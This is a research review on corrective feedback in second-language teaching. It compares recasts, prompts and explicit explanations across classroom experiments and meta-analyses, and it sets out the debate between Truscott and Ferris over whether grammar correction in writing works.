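The narrower explanation, that choral repetition trains children to repeat, seems better supported than the general hypothesis. The Japanese classes spent less of their time on lessons focused mainly on language (7%, compared with 32% in the French classes). There were also only two Japanese teachers, so personal style could explain part of the difference. The hypothesis is about lasting changes in what students know, but the recordings show only what they said next.

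### The gap between responding and learning

The repair rate in the Japanese classes may be high partly because learners were just repeating what the teacher said. Mackey and colleagues found some evidence that learners can repair an error without understanding the correction. The learners of English in their study changed what they had said after 58 corrections, but for 20 of these, their later comments did not show that they knew what the correction was about.

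Learners may also benefit from corrections they don't answer. Burrill describes a study by Nabei and Swain (2002) of Shoko, a Japanese learner of English who rarely noticed her teacher's corrections of form. Within a week of each lesson, Shoko took a test of sentences based on recasts from that lesson, and she got 56% right. Three weeks after the course ended, she got 78% right on sentences taken from the same tests. She is only one learner, and having seen the sentences before may have helped her.

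Longer-term studies have produced mixed results on whether repeating a recast matters. Lyster and Mori cite two classroom studies in which repeating a recast was associated with better results on later tests, and a laboratory experiment in which repetition may have been unrelated to learning.

Comparing response rates is also biased against some kinds of correction, because teachers choose which kind to use with which students. In Lyster and Ranta's most advanced class, 39% of the teacher's corrections were recasts, compared with 60% to 68% in the other three classes. Students in that class responded to 70% of corrections, while those in the other classes responded to 50% or fewer. Teachers probably save prompts for students who can answer them. A single student can also shift the results. In Panova and Lyster's class, a student who had asked the teacher why she did not correct his errors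 produced 53% of all the repairs after recasts.

Loewen and Philp (2006), in *Recasts in the Adult English L2 Classroom*, tested whether differences in uptake carried over to later performance. They recorded 17 hours of conversation-based lessons in 12 adult English classes with 118 learners. One to three days later, and again after about two weeks, they gave the learners oral tests on the errors their teachers had corrected. By Burrill's account, learners responded successfully to 83.1% of elicitations and 59.6% of recasts, but elicitations did not lead to significantly higher test scores (50% against 59.4%).

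This is good evidence against using repair rates to measure how much a correction teaches, but it doesn't show how much either kind of correction taught. Loewen and Philp could not give a pretest because they did not know in advance which errors the learners would make. Some learners may already have known the right form and made a slip. If teachers mostly elicited forms they thought students half knew, elicitation should have had an advantage on the tests, but the scores showed none.

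## Controlled experiments with human learners

In an experiment, unlike in the recorded lessons, the researcher chooses which learners get which corrections. Each group gets one kind of correction for its errors in a particular structure, and usually another group gets none. Tests before and after the lessons measure how much each group has improved.

### Correcting a rule that is too general

Carroll and Swain tested whether feedback could teach 100 Spanish speakers the limits of the "give him the book" pattern. They first taught the pattern as a simple change of word order, which makes errors such as "explain him the problem" likely.

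What a learner heard after an error depended on the group:

- Group A: an explanation of the general rule that the researchers hoped they would learn
- Group B: a statement that the response was wrong
- Group C: the right response, with no open statement that theirs was wrong
- Group D: a question asking whether they were sure
- Comparison group: nothing

After each of two feedback sessions, the learners produced sentences without feedback. Ellis and colleagues, who review the experiment, report that all four corrected groups did better than the comparison group both times, and that the group that heard explanations did best. Explanations also helped learners with new items. So feedback can help learners narrow an overgeneral rule, and even "wrong" or "are you sure?" helps somewhat.

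English verbs that allow the pattern in "give him the book" tend to be short, everyday words like *give*, *send* and *tell*, while longer verbs of Latin origin, like *explain*, *donate* and *describe*, mostly don't allow it. Explaining this rule has an obvious advantage because it lets a learner avoid "describe him the problem" without ever having made the mistake. Learners who know only that "explain him" is wrong may need a separate correction for each verb.

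Kim and Mathes (2001) repeated part of the experiment with 20 Korean adults, using two of its four kinds of feedback (explanations and recasts) and no uncorrected group. They found no significant difference between the two groups' gains. This is only weak evidence against the original result, because with about ten learners in each group, the true difference would have to be around 1.3 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

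Corrections without explanations seem to teach individual items more reliably than rules. Carroll, Swain and Roberge (1992), in *The role of feedback in adult second language acquisition*, trained 79 English-speaking adults on two rules for forming French nouns. (French makes nouns from verbs by adding endings such as *-age* and *-ment*, as in *lavage*, "washing", and *changement*, "change".) Some learners then received explicit correction for wrong answers, while the others worked through the same words without correction. The corrected learners did better on those words but showed no sign of having learned a general rule when everyone had to guess the answers for new words. Advanced learners were more likely than intermediate ones to learn outright exceptions.

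Carroll (2001) ran a similar experiment in English, again with 100 adults and the same kinds of feedback as in the dative study. The learners had to form nouns from verbs, such as "help" and "helping" from *help*. According to Ellis and colleagues' summary, every kind of feedback helped with the corrected words, but only the explanation and "are you sure?" groups, not the recast group, could generalise. It makes sense that explanations helped, but the "are you sure?" result is harder to explain because the question gives no information about the rule. Perhaps it made learners stop and look for a pattern.

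In Michael Tomasello and Carol Herron's "Down the Garden Path" (1988), a teacher deliberately led students into an overgeneralization and then corrected it. In an English version, students might practise *talked* and *walked*, and then be asked for the past tense of *go*. Students who made the error and were then corrected went on to handle the exceptions better than students who had learned them as exceptions from the start.

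This fits Saxton's idea that the contrast between a wrong form and the right one helps people learn. But the corrections contained more than a contrast. *The Case for Variety in Corrective Feedback Research* (Lyster and Ranta, 2013) describes how the teacher wrote the wrong form on the board, crossed it out, wrote the right form while saying it aloud, and then briefly explained it. The experiment therefore supports letting learners make a predictable mistake and then correcting it thoroughly, but it can't show which part of the correction helped them learn.

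### One hour on the English past tense

Ellis and colleagues compared recasts with metalinguistic explanations in three classes at a private language school in New Zealand. Most of the 34 learners came from East Asia, and on average they had studied English for seven years. One class of 12 received recasts, another class of 12 received explanations, and a class of 10 continued with its normal lessons.

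The two classes that received correction did a half-hour speaking task on each of two consecutive days. On the first day, learners worked in groups of three. They read a short story, gave back the text, and retold the story from pictures and a list of verbs, starting with "Yesterday, Joe and Bill…". On the second day, they described a character's day off while their classmates put pictures of it in order. The same researcher taught both classes. In the recast class, the researcher usually repeated only the corrected part of the sentence. In the explanation class, if a learner said "He kiss her", the researcher said "Kiss—you need past tense."

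An observer counted 52 recasts and 40 explanations. Learners received only about four recasts or three explanations each on average, although the tasks gave the rest of the class a reason to listen.

The main test measured whether learners could use the past tense without much time to think. They heard statements such as "An American invent Microsoft Word", marked whether they agreed with each one, and then repeated it in correct English.

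| Class | Before the lessons | Next day | 12 days later | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 38.9% | 49.7% | 69.4% | 30.5 points |
| Recasts | 23.6% | 36.1% | 44.4% | 20.8 points |
| No correction | 25.3% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 8.0 points |

After adjusting for pretest scores, Ellis and colleagues found no significant difference between the classes the next day. Twelve days later, the explanation class scored significantly higher than both other classes. The recast class scored higher than the uncorrected class, but the difference was not statistically significant.

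The final scores of 69% for explanations and 44% for recasts overstate the advantage of explanations, because 15 points of that 25-point gap existed before any correction. The standard deviation on the final test was about 21 points in these two classes, so the effect size is about 1.2 when calculated from the raw gap but less than 0.5 when calculated from the difference in gains.

Ellis and colleagues adjusted for the head start with an analysis of covariance, which estimates how well pretest scores predict later scores and subtracts the part of the final gap they predict. If each extra point on the pretest predicts one extra point later, the remaining gap is about 10 points; if it predicts half a point, the gap is about 17. A short pretest measures ability imprecisely, which weakens the prediction, so the method tends to subtract too little when one class really was better to begin with.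 The true advantage of explanations may therefore be smaller than the adjusted comparison suggests.

Oddly, the explanation class improved by about 20 points in the twelve days after its last correction, compared with 8 for the recast class and less than 2 for the uncorrected class. Ellis and colleagues think the explanations made learners more aware of the gap between what they said and what they should have said, which gradually helped them use the past tense fluently. They cite earlier research in which the benefits of instruction also grew over time.

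The school taught English for three to five hours a day, so between the two tests the learners had far more ordinary teaching than the single hour in the experiment. With only one class per condition, a good lesson on the past tense in the explanation class could have produced the same pattern.

Separating verbs that appeared in the lessons from new verbs makes the results more informative. The table shows scores before the lessons and on the final test.

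| Class | Verbs from the lessons | New verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 48.3% → 78.3% | 32.1% → 63.1% |
| Recasts | 25.0% → 58.3% | 22.6% → 34.5% |
| No correction | 21.0% → 42.0% | 27.1% → 27.1% |

On the verbs from the lessons, the recast class gained 33 points and the explanation class gained 30. On new verbs, the recast class gained 12 points and the explanation class gained 31. Recasts seem to have taught the practised verbs about as well as explanations did, but the learning transferred much less to new verbs. The head start matters less here because the comparison is between each class's gains on the two sets of verbs.

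The scores for practised verbs are imprecise, though, because only four test statements used them. All three tests also used the same statements, which may be why the uncorrected class improved by 21 points on verbs it had not practised in the experiment.

The results were less clear on a written test, in which learners judged sentences without time pressure. The explanation class ended with a significantly higher score than the recast class, which gained only 1 point. But the explanation class's gain of 10 points was no better than the 12 points gained by the uncorrected class, which had started lower. Most of these learners already knew the rule when they had time to think, so correction had little room to raise their scores.

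### Explanations and new sentences

An experiment with 58 English-speaking college students gives a cleaner test of explanations because the students knew no Latin at the start. Latin noun endings show who does what to whom, so *Parvulum spectat angelus* means "The angel looks at the boy", even though the word for "boy" comes first. English speakers tend to assume that the first noun is the subject.

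The students practised on computers by matching Latin sentences with translations or pictures. After every answer, the computer showed whether it was correct. It also gave 33 of the 58 students information about the grammar. The feedback stayed on the screen for five seconds in both groups, so the grammar group did not get extra time.

The students who received grammatical information did better than the other group on all four tests immediately afterwards. Two weeks later, they were significantly ahead only on the test that required building Latin sentences, which neither group had practised. The other group's gains were smaller but lasted better, and that group had also become faster at judging whether sentences were grammatical.

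Grammatical information gave students a more lasting advantage in understanding new written sentences, which was still significant after two weeks. At building sentences that had not appeared in practice, the group with grammatical information improved and kept most of the gain, while the other group didn't improve. This difference was significant at first but not two weeks later.

The advantage of explanations therefore shrank over time in the Latin experiment but grew in the New Zealand one. One possible reason, which neither experiment tested, is that explanations help people learn from later examples. The learners in New Zealand heard and used English every day after the experiment, while the Latin students probably had no further contact with the language.

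In two other studies in Ellis and colleagues' review, explanations did not always improve transfer or make gains last longer. Rosa and Leow (2004) taught 100 university students the Spanish equivalent of sentences like "If I had known, I would have come." One group received explanations and another chance to answer, and another learned only whether each answer was right. On multiple-choice tests, the explanation group did better with new sentences but not with old ones. On writing tests, it did better with old sentences but not with new ones. Muranoi (2000) worked with 114 Japanese students on English articles and gave some of them a grammar explanation after a speaking task that included corrections. Those students did better than students whose follow-up discussion was about meaning, but the advantage had disappeared on a second test five weeks later.

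### Teaching prompts against recasts

Leeman (2003) tested the positive and negative evidence in a recast separately. Each of 74 beginners in Spanish did a speaking task with a researcher, and the task targeted agreement between nouns and adjectives. The researcher gave one group recasts, pointed out a second group's errors without giving the correct form, and gave a third group no feedback but made the correct forms stand out in conversation. Only the first and third groups did better than a control group, and they did not differ from each other.

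The recasts therefore seem to have worked mainly as clear examples of the right form. This fits poorly with the direct contrast hypothesis, which predicts an extra benefit when the example comes straight after an error. It also suggests that beginners may learn little from a sign that something is wrong unless they can work out what to say instead.

Lyster (2004) compared recasts with a wider range of teaching prompts in French immersion classes. The 148 pupils were 10 or 11 years old and were learning whether nouns are masculine or feminine. Three groups had lessons on gender, followed by recasts for one group, prompts for another and no correction for the third. A control group had neither these lessons nor correction. All the pupils took four tests after the lessons and again eight weeks later.

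The pupils who received prompts did better than the control group on all eight measures, those who received recasts on five, and those who had only the lessons on four. These counts don't by themselves show that prompts work better than recasts, because two groups can have similar scores even if only one is significantly ahead of the control group. Accounts of the direct comparison differ. Ellis and colleagues list no significant difference between prompts and recasts, while Lyster and Ranta say recasts were as effective as prompts in speech but less effective in writing.

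French gender is an unusual case for a teaching prompt because there are only two options. The prompt withholds the right form, but a pupil who says *le maison* and realises that the article is wrong can work out that it should be *la maison*, even without having known the noun's gender. The experiment may therefore be a better test of whether retrieving an answer helps than of whether prompts can teach forms that learners don't know.

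In *One size fits all* (2006), Ammar and Spada tested whether the best correction depends on how much a learner already knows. They assigned three Grade 6 English classes near Montreal, with 64 pupils in total, one each to recasts, prompts and a control condition. The pupils were learning when to use *his* and *her*, which is difficult for French speakers because French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner.

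Pupils with high pretest scores learned equally well from recasts and prompts, but those with low scores learned more from prompts. A learner needs some knowledge to answer a prompt, and even the low scorers had some, because all the pupils had done the same instructional activities. They also had only two forms to choose between, *his* and *her*. Low scorers may have been less likely than high scorers to notice that a recast was a correction. The result is a reason to make corrections more obvious for weaker learners, but it does not show that withholding the answer works for a form they have never met.

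The experiment has the same weakness as the one in New Zealand, because each condition had only one class. Pupils in the same class share a teacher, classmates and other lessons, whose effects can be mistaken for an effect of the correction. A difference between stronger and weaker pupils within the classes is harder to explain this way, but the evidence for it would be more convincing if several classes had received each treatment.

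The effect of a correction also depends on the grammatical structure being corrected. Lyster and Ranta describe an experiment by Yang and Lyster (2010) with Chinese university students studying English. Prompts improved their regular past-tense forms more than recasts did, but the two were equally effective for irregular forms. After a prompt, a student can often build a regular form such as *visited* from a rule, but has to remember an irregular form such as *went*, so hearing it in a recast should be more useful if the student has forgotten it.

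### Whether these comparisons are fair to recasts

Goo and Mackey (2013), in *The case against the case against recasts*, argue that researchers have underestimated recasts. They say that more than 60 studies of interaction appeared in the previous 20 years and that many linked recasts to learning, while the claims that recasts don't work, or work less well than other feedback, came from a few studies with serious flaws. According to Lyster and Ranta's reply in the same journal, Goo and Mackey think that recasts and prompts are too different to compare and that researchers should stop comparing them.

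Goo and Mackey argue that prompted learners have an advantage because they get more chances to produce the right form, and suggest that researchers should let either both the prompt and recast groups respond or neither. Lyster and Ranta reply that learners who hear recasts also have an advantage, because they hear the correct form every time. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Lyster and Izquierdo (2009) in which learners could respond to prompts but not to recasts, and both groups learned equally well.

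A teacher choosing between the two doesn't need to remove the extra practice, because it is part of what a prompt does. But Goo and Mackey have a point if the aim is to find out why prompts work, because a difference in test scores can't show whether learners benefited from being told about the error or from having to retrieve the right form.

The prompts were also more varied than the recasts. In the classroom experiments by Lyster, by Ammar and Spada, and by Yang and Lyster, learners in the prompt groups might hear a question, a repetition of their error or a clue about the rule, whereas the other groups heard only recasts. Lyster and Ranta accept that this variety may have made prompts more effective, but they say the prompt groups did not receive more corrections overall.

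This concession seems more important than Lyster and Ranta suggest. Some of the prompts contained metalinguistic clues, and Ellis and colleagues found that such information helped learners with new verbs. Part of the advantage of prompts could therefore come from the grammatical information rather than from withholding the answer. To settle this, an experiment would need to compare prompts with and without these clues.

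Goo (2012) tried to make a fairer comparison by using one kind of metalinguistic feedback and giving learners no chance to correct themselves. In fill-in-the-blank exercises, 14 learners heard recasts and 32 heard a rule about when to leave out *that* in a question. (English speakers say "Who do you think called?", not "Who do you think that called?") Both groups did better than a control group, and neither did better than the other. Lyster and Ranta object that repeating the same rule after every error is not a normal teaching method. They also point out that the control group did not do the exercises, so it had less exposure to the structure. The second criticism also applies to the experiment in New Zealand, where the uncorrected class did not do the speaking tasks, so we can't tell from its low gain how much of the other classes' improvement came from correction.

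Goo and Mackey also object to studies that combine correction with grammar lessons. Lyster and Ranta have the better argument here. If every group has the same lessons and one group gets no correction, the lessons can't explain why the corrected groups do better. But the result applies only to correction that follows teaching. Recasts might compare differently with prompts in a class that hadn't already been taught the structure.

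Prior knowledge is harder to deal with. Goo and Mackey want researchers to test structures that learners have never encountered, because otherwise the feedback might only help them use what they already know. Lyster and Ranta reply that learners who don't know a structure at all are unlikely to attempt it in conversation, so there would be nothing to correct.

*Learning New Grammatical Structures in Task-Based Language Learning* (2015) describes an experiment that comes closer to what Goo and Mackey want. In it, 64 fourteen-year-olds learning German were randomly assigned to recasts, prompts or a control group. The two target structures were new to them: the dative case after a preposition, which is fairly complex, and the comparative, which is simpler. Recasts improved written accuracy more for the comparative than for the dative. This fits the idea that a single correct example is enough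 to reveal a simple pattern but not a complicated one, although the two structures differ in other ways too.

Goo and Mackey worry that what learners hear outside the experiment may affect the results. This is a serious problem in the New Zealand study, where learners could hear English during the twelve days between tests. Lyster and Ranta agree that researchers can reduce the problem by working in places where people don't use the language outside class, but they reject replacing long classroom studies with laboratory ones. Learners may behave differently when they are alone with a researcher, and several laboratory comparisons have found no difference between kinds of feedback. Recasts may be easier to notice in the laboratory, because a person talking to one attentive researcher has fewer distractions than a pupil in a class of 25.

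In classrooms, prompts seem to work at least as well as recasts, and sometimes better, for forms that students partly know. Lyster and Saito's averages across classroom studies are consistent with this. The evidence that the advantage comes from withholding the answer is much weaker. None of these findings makes a strong case against recasts. Lyster and Ranta say that the advantage of prompts has been smaller than they predicted, and they recommend that teachers use a mixture.

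### Explanations outside language teaching

The difference between learning an item and learning something more general also appears with factual material. Butler, Godbole and Marsh (2013) had students read passages and answer questions about them, then gave some students only the correct answer and others the correct answer with an explanation. On a later test, the two groups did about equally well on the original questions, but the students who had read explanations did better on new questions that required them to apply what they had learned. This benefit would not have shown up if the test had only repeated the original questions.

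## Pooled results from human studies, and the case against correcting grammar

Most experiments on correction had a few dozen learners, and several had only one class per condition. A meta-analysis combines many such studies by converting each result into an effect size, *d*, and averaging the effect sizes, often giving larger studies more weight. Averaging tends to cancel out chance differences between classes, but it doesn't remove flaws that the studies share. The average also depends on which studies the researcher includes.

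### Fifteen classroom experiments

Lyster and Saito pooled 15 classroom experiments on spoken correction, with 827 learners. After the lessons, corrected groups scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than control groups on average, which would put the typical corrected learner ahead of about 77% of the uncorrected ones. The advantage lasted, measuring 0.63 on tests within a week and 0.84 on tests two to six weeks later, a difference small enough to be chance. Control groups improved too, by 0.39 between pretest and posttest.

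The table gives the average effect of each kind of correction, with its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true averages that fit the data).

| Correction | Against control groups | From pretest to posttest |
|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.86) |
| Teaching prompts | 0.83 (0.56 to 1.10) | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.39) |
| Explicit correction | 0.84 (0.57 to 1.11) | 0.60 (0.23 to 0.97) |

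All three kinds of correction helped. Lyster and Saito treated two averages as reliably different only if their intervals did not overlap, and in the table only prompts and recasts in the second column meet that standard. The rule is strict, but the difference between prompts and recasts in the first column would also fall slightly short of the usual threshold in an ordinary significance test.

The comparison between prompts and recasts is fairly direct, because six of the seven studies with a recast group also had a prompt group. Learners in both groups therefore had similar lessons and took the same tests. This is reasonable evidence that classroom learners improve more with prompts than with recasts. Like the individual experiments, it doesn't show that withholding the answer causes the difference.

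Explicit correction is harder to rank. It comes first in one column and last in the other, mainly because the first average includes six studies and the second only three. The label also covers some elaborate teaching. Four of the six studies used the garden-path method. In another, teachers gave the right form with the rule. The sixth lasted a school year, and its only published example of a correction, "How many times?", is a prompt. So we can learn very little from the averages about the effect of simply saying "Not *visit*, *visited*."

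The intervals are also probably too narrow. Lyster and Saito treated 43 effect sizes from the 15 studies as independent, although several came from the same learners and two of the studies used the same participants. The advantage of prompts over recasts may survive a stricter analysis, but it is less certain than it looks in the table.

In the 15 studies Lyster and Saito pooled, more than seven hours of lessons with correction had an average effect of 1.13, compared with 0.57 for one to three hours, and younger learners benefited more than older ones. These studies can't separate the effect of age from that of the length of teaching, because two of the three long studies were the ones with children aged about 10 to 12. Lyster and Saito think age is the better explanation, because earlier research had given clearer results on age than on the length of teaching.

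### Why the averages disagree

Other researchers have pooled similar studies and got very different answers. *Domain definition and search techniques in meta-analyses of L2 research* (Plonsky and Brown, 2015) examined why 18 meta-analyses of feedback had different results. The averages ranged from −0.155, a slight harm, to 1.16, according to Truscott's *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*. Plonsky and Brown stress that the first step, deciding which studies belong, looks simple but involves a lot of subjective judgement.

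The highest figure, 1.16, comes from Russell and Spada (2006). Truscott points out that three of their 15 studies, with effects of 1.98, 1.25 and 2.18, measured only whether students could use corrections to fix the text in front of them. Russell and Spada also entered one result as 0.74 instead of −0.74 and left out three relevant studies with effects near or below zero. If 1.16 is a simple average of the 15 studies, dropping the three revision studies and fixing the sign lowers it to about 0.88, and adding the missing studies lowers it to about 0.66. Together, these changes remove almost half of the original figure, but what remains is close to Lyster and Saito's average.

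The setting matters too. Mackey and Goo (2007) pooled 28 studies of conversation with learners, 20 of which included spoken correction. Lyster and Saito report that the average effect in that analysis was 0.96 in laboratories and 0.57 in classrooms on immediate tests, and 1.20 in laboratories and 0.76 in classrooms on later tests. Recasts had an average effect of 0.96 in Mackey and Goo's analysis, where three quarters of the correction studies took place in laboratories, but only 0.53 in Lyster and Saito's analysis of classroom studies. This fits the idea that recasts are easier to notice in a laboratory, so they may be a weak form of correction in classrooms but not in general.

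Li (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Corrective Feedback in SLA*, pooled 33 studies and also found larger effects in laboratories. The overall effect was medium and lasted, and the effect of implicit feedback lasted better than that of explicit feedback. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lyster and Saito, because the two analyses divide corrections differently. "Sorry?" and "You need past tense" are both prompts, but only the second is explicit. Li's result is harder to reconcile with the New Zealand experiment on the past tense, where the benefit of explanations grew after the lessons ended. Neither result seems strong enough to rely on heavily, because the experiment was small and Li's comparison may reflect other differences between the studies that used implicit feedback and those that used explicit feedback.

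Researchers also worry about the "file-drawer problem", in which studies that find no effect are less likely to reach a journal. Lyster and Saito included only published work. Li included 11 doctoral dissertations and found that published studies did not show larger effects than the dissertations did. Truscott reports that Li's average effect was initially 0.70 or 0.88, depending on whether the calculation assumed one true effect for all studies or allowed the effect to vary. Removing extreme results and then adjusting for studies that were probably missing still lowered it to 0.56 or 0.53. Missing studies and outliers seem to have exaggerated the benefit of correction, but they don't account for all of it.

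Whether 0.55 is "medium" depends partly on convention. On the usual scale, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Plonsky and Oswald (2014) proposed higher thresholds of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 for comparisons between groups in research on second-language learning. By that standard, Li's final average and the effect of recasts in classrooms are small, and the effect of prompts is medium.

The grammar being taught could explain some of the disagreement. Schenck (2022), in *How Selection of a Target Feature Impacts Corrective Feedback*, pooled 13 studies of Chinese-speaking learners of English and concluded that the effect of a correction depends heavily on the grammatical feature. Explicit feedback seemed to help learners with more complex features. Recasts did better than implicit prompts on complex features with no close counterpart in Chinese.

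This is plausible, but the feature alone can't explain the differences in Schenck's list of results. Two of the studies gave learners both the right form and an explanation for errors with *a* and *the*, and the effect was 4.35 in one and 0.03 in the other. For the *-s* in "she works", recasts had an effect of 0.92 in a study that had learners repeat spoken sentences, and 0.11 in a study that had them write freely for 15 minutes. An effect as large as 4.35 probably reflects the test or the group more than the correction. The 13 studies include too few of each combination of feature, correction and test to separate these influences.

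### The case against correcting grammar

The most persistent critic of correction is John Truscott, a researcher in Taiwan who focuses mainly on writing. In *The Case Against Grammar Correction in L2 Writing Classes*, Truscott (1996) argued that teachers should stop correcting grammar entirely because correction doesn't make students more accurate and has drawbacks. Truscott agrees that accuracy matters and doesn't object to comments on content or clarity.

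The case against correcting grammar begins with a distinction between revising and learning. In a 1990 experiment by Fathman and Whalley, students who revised their compositions with a teacher's comments produced better final drafts than students who revised alone. Truscott replied that the teacher had helped with those compositions, but that nothing in the experiment suggested the students would write better in future. Truscott and Hsu tested this directly in a 2008 experiment. Students who received corrections did better when they revised, as in the earlier studies, but had no advantage on a new piece of writing.

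Truscott then turned to studies that followed whole courses:

- Semke (1984) divided students of German into four groups for ten weeks. They received comments on content, corrections, both, or marked errors to correct themselves. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and those who received only comments on content wrote more fluently.
- Robb, Ross and Shortreed (1986) compared four kinds of feedback, from full corrections to a count of the errors in each line. By the end of the course, the groups wrote about equally well.
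- Kepner (1991) gave some students of Spanish corrections with brief explanations and gave others comments on content. After 12 weeks, there was no significant difference in accuracy, but the second group's writing had better content.
- Sheppard (1992) had teachers discuss either errors or content with students. Both groups improved their verb forms equally, but only the content group got better at marking where sentences end.

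Sheppard's study is also the source of the argument about avoidance. The corrected students used fewer subordinate clauses by the end of the course, and Sheppard thought fear of mistakes had made them write more simply. If so, a falling error count could mean that students have stopped attempting difficult sentences rather than improved, and a teacher could not easily tell which.

The last argument against correction is that it takes up hours that teachers and students could spend on something else. In *25 years on, the written error correction debate continues*, Mohebbi (2021) asked Truscott what should replace correction. Truscott found the question odd, since a practice that does nothing needs no replacement, and said that teachers never have enough time for everything else a writing class needs. Truscott did suggest giving students much more experience of reading good writing.

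In *The effect of error correction on learners' ability to write accurately*, Truscott (2007) gave a best estimate that correction does slight harm, and concluded that any benefit was very likely to be very small. Across five studies with an uncorrected comparison group, the average effect was −0.155, the lowest in Plonsky and Brown's range. In seven studies, corrected students improved by an average of only 0.148 over their own earlier work.

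These figures are so low because Truscott counted only tests of practical use, in which people write to express their ideas, and left out exercises on a single rule. Many of the comparison groups also received comments on content. Other researchers have excluded such studies because they do not isolate the effect of correction. Truscott answers that teachers need these comparisons because a teacher who stops correcting will do something else instead. That seems right for a teacher deciding how to use marking time, but a study in which correction works only as well as another kind of help can't show that correction teaches nothing.

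Some of the individual studies are weaker evidence against correction than Truscott's summary suggests. Kepner's result was not statistically significant, but in Russell and Spada's analysis it has an effect size of 0.39 in favour of correction, so it hardly shows that correction is useless. Robb and colleagues' study had no uncorrected group. In Sheppard's study, the corrected group's writing became simpler, but the difference from the other group was not significant, so the evidence for avoidance is weak.

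Counting all errors together can also hide an improvement in one type. Suppose articles account for 15% of a student's errors and correction removes a third of those. The total falls by only 5%, which would almost certainly be too small to detect in a study with 30 students per group. Someone who cares about overall accuracy could fairly call that a small improvement, even though the student has learned something about articles.

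Truscott's most interesting evidence is that correction had smaller effects in longer studies. Li found this for mostly spoken correction, and Kang and Han (2015) found a similar pattern in writing. Truscott reasons that if correction works, more of it should work better. In the interview, he mockingly concludes that a teacher who trusts this research should correct one assignment and then never correct again.

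Truscott attributes the smaller effects in longer studies to study design, not to extra correction undoing the earlier benefit. Short studies tend to be artificial, with a narrow rule and a test that resembles the lesson, while long ones use realistic teaching and realistic tests. If he is right, the pattern is a good reason to distrust large effects from short studies, but it is little help in deciding how much correction a student should get. Lyster and Saito, however, found the largest effects in the longest studies, and larger effects when learners spoke or wrote fairly freely (0.97) than when they judged whether sentences were grammatical (0.45). These results are the opposite of what Truscott's account predicts, although only five studies had the freer kind of test, and those tests may not meet his standard for practical use because researchers usually design them to bring out the corrected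 structure.

### Ferris's reply and the later experiments

Dana Ferris, who studies the teaching of writing, replied in 1999 that Truscott had lumped together very different kinds of correction, given to different students in studies that were hard to compare, and had overstated the negative results. Poor correction may well be useless, but selective, clear correction could still help some students. Ferris separated errors that break a teachable rule, such as those in verb endings and articles, from errors that have no rule to look up, such as an odd choice of word. Students also want correction, and lecturers in other subjects may mark them down for mistakes.

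Truscott thought this reply misplaced the burden of proof, because a time-consuming practice needs evidence in its favour. His argument was strong given the evidence available in the 1990s. In *The "Grammar Correction" Debate in L2 Writing* (2004), Ferris accepted that the existing research was too incomplete and inconsistent for firm conclusions either way. The field needed experiments that included uncorrected groups and tested students on new pieces of writing.

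Several studies followed. In one of the best known, Bitchener and Knoch (2010) tracked 52 learners of English in New Zealand for ten months. They corrected only two uses of articles, *a* for the first mention of something and *the* for later mentions. All three groups that received corrections were more accurate than the control group on every later piece of writing, and adding an explanation to the correction made no difference.

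Truscott objects that experiments like this teach one unusually simple rule and usually test it with the same kind of exercise that the learners practised on. By his account, a later replication by Ekiert and di Gennaro found that the narrow focus had made the correction look much more successful than it was. Someone who learns to write "a man… the man" may still misuse *the* elsewhere. This is again a problem of transfer and, at worst, also one of restraint, if learners apply the simple rule where it doesn't belong.

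The pooled results support part of this objection. Kao and Wible (2011) separated studies of focused correction, which targets one or two kinds of error, from studies of unfocused correction, which covers many. Focused correction had an average effect of about 0.8, and unfocused correction had no reliable effect. Truscott notes that the focused study with the most realistic test had a smaller effect, close to 0.4. *A research synthesis of unfocused feedback studies in the L2 writing classroom* found that the effects of unfocused correction varied widely, and called for more research on whether they last.

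A larger experiment gives the best answer to Truscott. Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012) corrected all kinds of errors in the writing of 268 secondary-school students in the Netherlands. Some students received the right forms, and others only had their errors marked. One comparison group edited their own work without help. Another wrote something new, which tests the claim that extra practice is a better use of the time. Both corrected groups were more accurate in new writing, and their sentences were no simpler. So students can learn from broad correction without resorting to simpler sentences, at least over the few weeks the experiment lasted.

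Kang and Han's average effect for written correction was 0.54, about the same as Li's for mainly spoken correction. Brown, Liu and Norouzian (2023) have since pooled 52 controlled studies in *Effectiveness of written corrective feedback in developing L2 accuracy*. They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible effects and narrows it using the evidence. This suits a field with many small studies because the result shows how probable each size of effect is. They found a moderate effect. They were also the first to separate short-, medium- and long-term results in a meta-analysis, and they found good evidence that the effect lasts.

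Brown and colleagues also found that giving the right form, marking the error and explaining the rule had similar effects in written correction. That differs from the spoken results, where prompts did better than recasts. The most likely reason is that students can hardly mistake a written correction for conversation, and the form seems to matter less once learners know they are being corrected. An average across many structures and tests could also hide real differences, such as an advantage for explanations on new items.

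Truscott was right that better revisions don't show learning, and that tests of one simple rule exaggerate how much correction improves a student's writing. But the evidence since 2008 doesn't support the stronger claim that correction does not work. Most of the results on both sides fit a moderate benefit for the corrected errors, which shrinks as the test gets closer to ordinary writing. The possible harms are less well studied. *Every Advantage has its Disadvantage* (2025), an article on the side effects of teachers' feedback, points out that earlier reviews concentrated on the benefits.

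### Feedback outside language lessons

Feedback can do harm elsewhere. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effects from studies of many kinds of task, in and out of school. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but over a third of the effects were negative.

Some of the 607 effects would be negative by chance. They came from 23,663 observations, or about 39 each. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, and each study split its observations evenly between two groups, about 10% of the results would still fall below zero. Far more results were negative than chance alone can explain, so some feedback does seem to make people perform worse.

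Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task and becomes less effective when it directs attention to the self. A student who hears "You need past tense" can think about the verb, while one who hears "You're still careless with verbs" may think about being careless. Much of the feedback in their analysis told people how well they had done but not how to improve, so the result doesn't directly measure how often corrections do harm. It does suggest that a correction's tone and target can matter as much as its form.

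Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen (2015) compared the content of feedback more directly. They pooled 70 effects from 40 studies of computer-based lessons in various subjects.

| Feedback after an answer | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | 0.05 |
| The right answer | 0.32 |
| An explanation, hint or other elaboration | 0.49 |

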